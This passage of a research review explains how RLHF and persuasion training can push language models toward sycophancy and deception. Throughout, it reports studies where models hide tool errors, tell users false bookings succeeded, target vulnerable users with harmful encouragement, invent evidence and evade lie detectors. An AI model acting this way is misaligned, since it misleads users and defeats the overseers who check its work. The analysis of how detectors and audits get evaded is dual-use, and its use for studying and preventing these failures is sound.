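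Stronger training reverses this. As β rises, the absurd answers disappear and no longer lower the average reward for agreement, while ordinary agreeing answers still receive higher rewards than corrections. If agreement starts at 10%, it reaches 13% at β = 1 and 34% at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues warn about this sensitivity to the highest-reward answers, which can either increase or reduce agreement. In their example, a few corrections with very high rewards eventually reverse an early rise in agreement. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of strong optimization from average rewards alone.

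Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters may favour agreement with a false claim because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if sharing the mistake is the main reason, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up buttons. The user is then in the same position as the manager in Prendergast's yes-man problem.

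One experiment measured how often reward models score answers that agree with the user above answers that correct them. It used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes what the model has said. Each prompt received 64 answers written under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to correct them. Public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

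Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gap may reflect style, because a model told to be supportive also writes more warmly. They then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N increased, agreement became more common on the prompts with a positive gap and less common on the rest. They used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the answers, so this is good evidence that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's, but it doesn't test whether biased raters caused the gap.

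The remedy they propose is a penalty on agreement when the user is wrong. They ask for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all those that agree no more often than the starting model, and prove that exactly one exists. The developer can obtain it by subtracting

(1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

from the reward of each agreeing answer, where M₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example with one absurd claim in ten, the penalty at β = 4 is 0.38, which returns agreement to 10%, even though the average gap was slightly negative and suggested that no penalty was necessary.

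The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had. To apply it, the developer must know, for each prompt, whether the user is wrong and whether the answer endorses the error. Shapira and colleagues note that agreement can be hard to detect, since it may be implicit, and that training may produce answers that the detector misses. Knowing whether the user is wrong can be just as hard. It is easy on questions with an answer key, but where raters reward agreement because they can't tell who is right, applying the penalty requires information that the raters lacked.

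### Evaluators who see part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from what raters see, whereas the results so far start from what they prefer. In its model, an agent takes a series of actions, and its true return is the total reward for everything that happens. The evaluator sees only a record, such as a log file, forms a belief about the events behind it, and tends to prefer records that suggest a higher return. If the same events always leave the same record, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns to maximise this apparent return.

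The apparent return can be too high or too low. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which evaluators overrate what it does, counting cases where they underrate it as zero. Its underestimation error is the reverse. Lang and colleagues use the two errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to some reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
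- A policy shows overjustification if it has a smaller underestimation error and a lower true return. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, at a price that isn't worth paying. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem says that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to evaluators, then the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best one. The proof is short. For any policy,

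apparent return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error.

The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so its apparent value minus its actual value is larger than the best policy's. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must involve more overestimation or less underestimation.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the two will occur, so Lang and colleagues work through small examples to find out. In one, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. An evaluator who knew that the agent had hidden a failure would subtract a further x.

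| After installing the driver, the agent | True return | What the log shows about CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | nothing |
| tries and succeeds | 11 | success |
| tries, fails and shows the error | −4 | an error |
| tries, fails and hides the error | −4 − x | nothing |

Let s be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing about CUDA. Such a log then looks worth 1 − s(5 + x). Hiding a failure looks better than showing it if this exceeds −4, which is the case when

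s < 5 / (5 + x).

The value of x reflects how much evaluators object to hiding a failure, apart from the failure itself. If x is 1, RLHF stops rewarding concealment only when the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a blank log conceals a failure. If x is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. If evaluators object only to the failure, x is zero, and showing the error is never the better choice, however suspicious they are. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts.

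The threshold is again G/(G + L), here with G = 5 and L = x, because an agent that hides gains 5 if the evaluator suspects nothing and loses x if the evaluator is certain. Suspicion therefore deters concealment just as a probability of being caught does. But it takes the evaluator no effort and provides no new information about what the agent did, so an agent that stopped after the driver for a good reason is suspected equally.

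High suspicion from the human evaluator is harmful when stopping is the right choice. Suppose an attempt at CUDA has only a 10% chance of success, x is 1 and s is 90%. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4 because the blank log resembles a hidden failure. An open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore produces overjustification, training the agent to make an open attempt that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

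Less suspicion doesn't solve the problem either, because a secret attempt looks better than stopping no matter how suspicious the evaluator is. If the attempt fails, it leaves a blank log, just as stopping does, and if it works, the success is visible. Stopping is the best policy whenever the chance of success is above zero but below a third, but ordinary RLHF can't select it.

### Knowing the policy is not enough

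Signalling theory assumes that in equilibrium, receivers' beliefs match what senders do. Lang and colleagues' evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy, and they prove that this causes the gap between apparent and true return. If the evaluator knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly, apparent and true return are equal for every policy. For example, an agent that always hides failures can't inflate its record with such an evaluator, who reads every blank log as a failure.

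Suppose the chance of success is 50% and x is 1. A policy that always attempts CUDA has a true return of 3 if it hides failures and 3.5 if it shows them. An evaluator with a suspicion of 50% values the hiding policy at 4.5. An evaluator who knows the policy values a blank log at −5 and a success at 11, which average to the true return of 3.

Lang and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, and even if it were true, it wouldn't make ordinary RLHF safe. Their proposition concerns evaluators who judge whole policies, whereas raters in RLHF compare answers. The difference is large in the coding example. Suppose a fifth of the assistant's programs fail, and a working program is worth 1, a failing program with a warning 0.5, and a failing program presented as finished 0. A policy that always warns of failures is worth 0.9 on average and one that never does is worth 0.8, so an evaluator choosing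 between the two policies would pick the honest one.

Suppose a rater knows that the policy never warns and scores a single answer. "Finished" is true 80% of the time, so it deserves 0.8, while an answer with a warning deserves 0.5. Both scores are right on average, but training on them still rewards the policy for concealing each failure. If the policy always warned and the rater knew it, "finished" would score 1, and the policy would gain even more from concealment. An equilibrium requires both that beliefs are accurate and that no sender gains by switching. Accurate scores for individual answers don't ensure the second condition.

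### Fixed, refitted and committed evaluators

In the same example, much depends on whether and how the evaluator responds to the policy. If each warning has to name an input on which the program fails, a rater can check it in seconds. Adding a false warning to a working program then gains nothing, and warnings always score 0.5.

If the reward model is fixed and the starting model is honest, the reward model keeps giving "finished" a score close to 1. The odds of concealment grow by a factor of e^(0.5β), and only the KL penalty slows this growth.

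Refitting the reward model on new answers lowers the score for "finished" as the policy conceals more failures. Whether this limits concealment depends on how many programs fail. If a fifth fail, "finished" is still true 80% of the time when the policy conceals every failure. Its score stays well above the 0.5 that a warning gets, so the refitted reward model keeps rewarding concealment. If 60% fail, perhaps because the tasks are harder, "finished" is true only half the time when the policy conceals two thirds of its failures. It then scores 0.5, so concealing a failure no longer scores higher than warning about it. The result is a hybrid equilibrium in which the policy warns about a third of its failures and conceals the rest.

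Whether repeated training reaches this equilibrium depends on how strongly each round optimizes the reward. If each round penalizes distance from the previous round's policy, the optimal new policy is the previous one reweighted by the current rewards, as *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes. Suppose 10% of failures are concealed at first and the reward model is refit perfectly after every round. At β = 4 per round, the concealed share rises to 33%, 49%, 57% and 61% over the first four rounds and smoothly approaches 67%. At β = 40, it jumps to almost 100% in the first round and later swings between about 35% and nearly 100% without settling. Weaker optimization per round with frequent refitting avoids the swings, but still leads to two thirds of failures being concealed.

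Committing to audits changes the reward for each individual answer. Suppose specialists check a fixed, random share of answers, catch every concealed failure among them, and give it a zero. If admitting a failure scores 0.5 and "finished" scores 0.8 when the policy conceals every failure, they must check at least 37.5% of answers to remove the incentive to conceal. As the policy becomes more honest, "finished" becomes more believable. If raters notice and raise its score to 1, the gain from an undetected concealment grows from 0.3 to 0.5, and the required share rises to 50%. A developer who combines audits with refitting should therefore set the audit rate high enough for the case where raters fully trust "finished".

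The zero must also be applied directly to the answer that earned it. If the developer only adds the audit results to the data for the next reward model, and that model can't distinguish a concealed failure from a working program, it will assign 0.8 to every report of "finished". This lowers the reward for working and broken programs alike, so the audits achieve no more than ordinary refitting with well-informed raters.

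Lang and colleagues consider another approach, correcting for raters' beliefs while leaving the raters as they are. If the developer knew exactly what a rater infers from each record, the learning algorithm could work backwards from the rater's preferences to the true return. This correction found the best policy in three of four small test cases where ordinary RLHF failed. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. A reward function that gives success a very high value with suppression and a low value without it fits the data perfectly, and more comparisons wouldn't rule it out.

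### From the optimum to a real run

These calculations assume that each output's reward is known and stable. A reward model is most reliable near the answers it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the KL penalty keeps the policy in that region, and that without it training can settle on a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. At high β, the formula therefore gives the optimum for a reward that may no longer reflect anything the raters believe.

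Small errors in the reward matter most near a threshold. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when several actions earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in reward can abruptly switch which policy is best. In the worked example with no KL penalty, all answers are misleading if the developer checks 24% of them, but none are if the developer checks 26%. With the penalty at β = 4, the shares of misleading answers are about 12% and 9%. Xu also shows that rewarding randomness, which is closely related to the KL penalty, removes such jumps, though the policy then earns somewhat less reward than it could.

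The formula also describes only the end point of training, not how training gets there. Suppose one answer in a million uses a trick that earns 5 more reward than an honest answer. At β = 4, the optimum multiplies the trick's odds by about 485 million, so 99.8% of answers use it. But a run that samples 100,000 answers has only a 10% chance of producing the trick once, and training can't reinforce an answer that never occurs. A safe result may therefore mean only that the run was too short to find the trick. With the same reward, a longer run or a starting model that tries the trick more often could end very differently.

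Rad and colleagues study tasks such as coding, where an automatic checker passes or fails each answer and makes mistakes in both directions. They find that the direction of learning depends only on whether the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it does, even slightly, training eventually eliminates wrong answers. This requirement is far weaker than G/(G + L) because a correct answer earns as much as a wrong one that passes, so G is zero. The result assumes that all wrong answers to a task are equally likely to pass, and that the model sometimes gets the task right. If it never does, training has no correct answer to reinforce. The model can then only admit failure or bluff, and G is above zero again if admitting failure earns less than an undetected bluff.

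Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real network can learn a strategy that applies to many. *Physics of RL* studies this with a toy model in which some behaviour comes from explicit reasoning about what earns reward, and other behaviour earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, the explicit strategy works on every task, so it gains more when the training tasks are more varied. With enough variety, it dominates even if it was very rare at the start. The same logic would apply to a general habit of telling evaluators what they want to hear. Training could strengthen the habit on tasks where it is harmless, and it could then appear in tasks where nobody can check the answer.

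## Experiments that train models on the approval of limited evaluators

The formulas describe what training does once misleading answers earn more reward than honest ones. To test whether that happens in practice, researchers have trained language models on the approval of evaluators whose ability to check answers is limited and doesn't improve during training. The best-known of these experiments is also the most disputed.

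### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave models two kinds of task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for it. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

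Both models were trained on simulated human approval rather than correctness. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and another had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This was meant to mimic real raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

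Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They all earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Increase |
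|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points, as the underlying rates show. In relative terms, false approvals rose by about 60% in both cases. The models hardly became more accurate. Raters were wrong about 58.5% of the reading answers from the model trained on imitated judgements, which is worse than chance.

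The raters made an effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on writing a few tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of these tests, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. In the reading task, the trained model invented evidence that was more believable and contradicted itself less.

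Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that when they re-ran the reading experiment with the published code, a trained model picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

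The code turned out to cut each story off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Rad and colleagues' reassuring result on imperfect checkers doesn't apply in such a case. Training could reward little besides how convincing an argument sounded. The policy also couldn't admit that it didn't know, because the task required it to pick an answer.

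Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and added a check on whether its quotations were genuine. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, where the original experiment had stayed at about 50%. (An appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70%, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.)

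Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentions these restrictions, and that the earlier judges had other help in spotting false arguments.

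The reply is fairly persuasive about the evaluator, since the experiment was designed to study a weak one. It is much less persuasive about the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide most of the story from the model that has to answer.

The critique repeats only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. It leaves the programming result untested, even though that experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues also blame the failure they reproduced entirely on the missing text, but one of their own runs casts doubt on this. When they removed the text again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. The older model or its prompts must therefore have contributed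 to the failure.

They also didn't repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. If raters approved 70% of them, as they did after training in the original experiment, then with 28% of answers wrong, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and approved. Before training in the original experiment, that figure was about 23%, because about half of the answers were wrong and raters approved 47% of those. So better access to the truth could reduce the number of people misled even if the remaining errors became harder to spot.

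The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original paper's title. Training on the approval of limited evaluators made wrong answers more convincing when the model had little chance of being right. The one attempt to repeat the experiment found that training improved accuracy instead when the model could find the right answer and the evaluator could recognise it. Stronger models will less often lack the ability to answer tasks like these correctly, but developers also train them on problems at the edge of their ability, where answers are also hardest to check.

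### Feedback from users

Wen and colleagues' raters were annotators, paid to judge answers to other people's questions. Developers are also interested in training on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up at the end of a chat, because it is free and plentiful. Chandna and colleagues think the case for worrying about this kind of feedback is much stronger. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already co-led an experiment on user feedback.

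In that experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

In one setting, a user asks for help booking something like a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model mentioned the error. During training, the model stopped mentioning it and learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or suggested the trip might not be a good idea. The hidden error is much like the one in Lang and colleagues' software installation example,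 but here an actual language model learned to conceal it.

In another setting, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or violence. Not all users would plausibly reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues let only 2% of them do so. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

Feedback from the other 98% of users didn't stop the model from targeting the vulnerable 2%, because it could tell the two groups apart. Suppose encouragement earns 1 more than good advice from a vulnerable user and 1 less from anyone else. Compared with giving everyone good advice, encouraging everyone would lower the average reward by 0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02. The model could identify these users from a description of the user's character. The descriptions of vulnerable users hinted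 at gullibility, but the targeting also appeared without that hint.

Annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The difference shrinks when annotators have the conversations themselves, since they reveal something about who they are.

Williams and colleagues show that a small group of vulnerable users can be enough to teach a model harmful behavior, but they don't measure how many real users are vulnerable. They wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful answers, and they call one of their other settings unrealistic. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could also easily miss the behavior. Scores often barely changed after training, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were vulnerable.

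### Ratings before and after the outcome

Customers who rate a booking assistant right after the chat do so before they get to the airport and find out whether what it told them was true. As with the news outlets, it may help if evaluators learn the truth before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* by changing when evaluators give their feedback.

In the main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the product details. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer and compares pairs of conversations. In ordinary RLHF it compares them immediately, while in the alternative it first makes its purchase and sees a simulation of the outcome.

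The researchers score each customer's benefit as −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet their requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scores up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. With Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, training on immediate feedback produced near-perfect ratings but an average benefit of −0.71. Since only buying an unsuitable product scores below zero, at least 71% of customers must have done so. Training on feedback given after the outcome produced lower ratings but an average benefit of 0.18.

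Two hundred real people then tried chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, half of them with each version.

| Result with real people | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

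The first row is worrying for a developer because people liked the two chatbots about equally when a company would normally ask for a rating. The developer could not have used those ratings to tell which chatbot was misleading people.

This is some of the best evidence in the area because it involves real people, a proper comparison and a large difference. But the people only tested the finished chatbots, and a language model supplied all the training feedback. The products were also invented, so nobody lost any money.

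The method depends on somebody being able to work out the consequences, which is easy for a television with a list of features but harder for a program with a rare bug. If the bug affects only dates before 1970, a simulated user who never enters one would be as satisfied as the five-minute rater. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, though. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the larger model, the average benefit was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot can't influence these mistakes through what it tells the customer, so training doesn't reward it for exploiting them.

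### Rewards for winning

Sometimes the person who judges the output is the person the developer wants to persuade. Advertisers want sales and candidates want votes, and a false message does not automatically hurt either of them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, biographies and news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the winning messages, and in one version also to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for false claims. These are the shares of messages it flagged in that second version:

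| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking number, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen on social media. The same kind of training made disinformation less common for Llama. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

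The connection between winning and lying is weaker than the abstract suggests. Qwen's trained sales pitches won only about half a percentage point more often than chance against its original ones, yet misrepresentation increased. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. One round of choosing the better of two messages can at most double the share of a rare kind of message, so changes were likely to be small. Qwen's disinformation more than doubled, perhaps because imitating the winners changed its style more generally.

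El and Zou also had real people compare Llama's sales pitches, and these people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that training on a simulated audience can produce pitches that appeal to real people. It doesn't show that false claims made the pitches appealing, since GPT-4o found misrepresentation in fewer than 3% of them.

Much stronger training on persuasion produced a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger Qwen model acted as a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability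 over three rounds of argument.

With a juror who started at 10%, the two untrained models raised the probability by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when playing a seller showing a house or a nutritionist giving advice, although they had not trained on either role.

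A more sceptical juror did not stop the prosecutor from making things up. By the end of training, about 73% of trials contained false information when the juror started with a 50% belief in guilt, and nearly all did when the juror started at 10%. The lower starting belief gave the prosecutor more to gain from persuading the juror, without adding a penalty for lying.

Across 8,800 arguments, Wei and colleagues found that the tactics most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind included misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and false information, but also some legitimate ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was legitimate. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also used reinforcement learning to make small models more persuasive, but measured persuasion rather than honesty.

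The Old Bailey game is an extreme case because the prosecutor argues for conviction however weak the evidence is, and no defence lawyer answers. The juror is also a language model, so the result may partly depend on which arguments work on that particular model. The game is a good test of what training does when false claims carry no penalty, but we can't reliably infer from it how often real people would believe those claims.

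### Whether the model knows

Knowing whether these models still had access to the truth when they made false claims helps distinguish simple errors from responses to the reward.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for an answer in the shopping experiment. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. They used chatbots already trained on immediate feedback for *RLHS*, so the study examines the same training more closely and does not independently replicate it. They varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted.

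| What Llama-3-8B knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In signalling theory terms, the chatbot's claim that a product had the feature lost most of its information. Suppose half of the products have the feature, and the chatbot knows which. Before training, a customer who heard the claim could be 88% sure it was true. After training, the customer could be only 59% sure, which is not much better than the 50% they started with.

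To measure what the chatbot "believed", the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Their index of indifference is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between those probabilities and what the chatbot told customers. The index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had become less committed to reporting the truth but had mostly not become confused about it.

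That is evidence against simple error, but it doesn't show deliberate deceit. A model that learned to answer yes to every customer, without taking into account what any of them believes, would also score high on the index.

The results for the prosecutor models are more mixed. Wei and colleagues showed models claims that they had invented and asked whether the evidence supported them. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that the claims were invented, and they did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. Training had therefore left them somewhat less able to recognise the truth, as well as less committed to it. The shopping and courtroom experiments used different models, tasks and ways of asking, any of which could explain why their results differ.

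Written reasoning is not conclusive evidence either, because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer. When they let their models reason before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The models also often showed a willingness to manipulate users for the users' supposed benefit.

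Detectors that read a model's internal activity have similar trouble. One such method was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but Wen and colleagues found that it did little better than guessing on their own models. One explanation is that their models believed their wrong answers, so there was no lie to detect.

Some misleading answers contain no false statements. For example, a chatbot can praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its high risks. Liang and colleagues call this paltering, and a rater who checks each sentence for accuracy would miss it. In the shopping experiment, training made paltering 57.8 percentage points more common and also more harmful. Other things being equal, customers who encountered it ended up about 0.49 worse off on the benefit scale before training and about 0.89 worse off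 afterwards.

These labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because a language model assigned them and people often disagreed about which answers were misleading in this way. The effect was also much weaker outside the shop. The same training increased paltering by only about 8 points on 2,400 scenarios involving other kinds of assistant.

### Attempts to train it away

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, with limited success. They mixed ordinary safety training data into each round, up to three quarters of the total, but this didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round. In the booking example, this stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed.

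Wei and colleagues tried telling their prosecutor models which tactics were unacceptable and training them on clean examples first. Both reduced misconduct at the start, but most of the improvement disappeared once training on persuasion began, even though the rules sometimes appeared in the models' reasoning just before the models broke them.

They also taught the models to recognise invented evidence. The models became nearly perfect at this, but while false claims were still rewarded, they kept using forbidden tactics about as often as before.

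Penalties reduced the use of forbidden tactics, as the theory of lying costs would predict. When each kind of forbidden tactic reduced the prosecutor's reward by 0.3, equivalent to 30 percentage points of the juror's belief, the average number used per trial fell by 55–57% after 200 steps. The models also gained much less persuasive power than those trained without the penalty. Pressure on the juror declined more than distortion of the facts did.

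The same language model identified the forbidden tactics during training and counted them afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from prosecutors learning to distort the evidence in ways this model doesn't detect.

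## Experiments that change how well outputs are checked

When a checker penalizes the lies it recognizes, training may make the policy honest, or it may replace those lies with others that the checker misses. Developers can't use the threshold G/(G + L) to predict which will happen, because it assumes that the checker catches every lie with the same probability. Experiments that vary the quality of checking show how much the result of training depends on whether that assumption holds.

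### A lie detector and two kinds of rater

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) considers a developer with two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice that it is a lie. Expensive raters recognize lies and reject them, but the developer can't afford to show them every answer, so it uses a lie detector to choose which ones they see. The detector is a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity and trained on about 3,000 examples in which the developer already knows which answer is the lie.

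The experiment used 65,000 examples written by language models. In one example, an app's assistant has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. There are two prepared answers, one admitting the incident and one denying it. Every deceptive answer contradicts information that the assistant has just read, so ignorance can't explain the false answer.

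The reward was 2 for a lie that got past the detector, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that the detector flagged. If the detector catches a random share t of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is more than 1 only when t is below one third. This is the usual threshold with G = 1 and L = 2. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be more than good enough.

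It wasn't. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. GRPO reinforces the better of the policy's own answers. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs written in advance. These are three of the trained policies:

| Training method | Lies that the detector catches | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
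| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, most policies trained against the weaker detectors lied in more than 85% of their answers. Answers became mostly honest at a detection rate somewhere between 60% and 75%, about twice the theoretical threshold. With DPO, the share of lies stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

### Why honesty can fail above the threshold

The calculation assumes that the detector misses lies at random. A real detector misses some kinds of lie much more often than others, and GRPO reinforces the lies that the detector misses. A particular kind of lie can then receive more reward than the truth, even when the average lie receives less.

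The reweighting formula for RLHF shows how much it can matter whether a lie detector misses lies at random or always misses the same ones. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers are lies and the detector catches 80% of them. If it misses a random fifth of lies, every lie gets an average reward of −0.4. If it always misses the same fifth, those lies get a reward of 2 every time.

| Optimization pressure (β) | Lies after training, if misses are random | Lies after training, if the detector always misses the same fifth |
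|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 55% |
| 10 | practically none | 99.8% |

In the last column, weak training reduces lying because the lies that the detector catches disappear first. Stronger training then makes the lies that the detector misses more common. A developer who tested the policy early in the run would conclude that the detector was working.

Cundy and Gleave varied the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to the model it started from. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty produced policies that lied in roughly 90% of their answers, nearly always undetected. As they strengthened the penalty, the share of lies fell towards zero, because the starting model for this stage was mostly honest. The strength of the penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

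If training can always find the lies that a detector misses, even a detection rate of 95% shouldn't keep policies honest. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn from. The detector missed about 25,000 of the lies in the training data at a detection rate of 57%, but only about 3,000 at 95%. With so few, the reward model may never have learned what the undetected lies had in common, and so it gave all lies low scores. To test this, they built a reward model that learned the exact reward of each answer. Policies trained on it needed a better detector to stay honest. They still lied about 90% of the time at a detection rate of 70%, and about 25% at 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the shortage of examples fully explains the pattern, but some of the honesty in the first experiment did come from a weakness in the reward model, which a more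 capable one might not have.

DPO is limited in a different way, because the policy never tries out its own answers during training and so gets little chance to discover which lies succeed. It mostly learns how often raters preferred the lie in the prepared pairs, and that share falls steadily as the detector improves. Varying the KL penalty made no significant difference. DPO was the safer method here, but developers often prefer methods like GRPO because they tend to produce better models.

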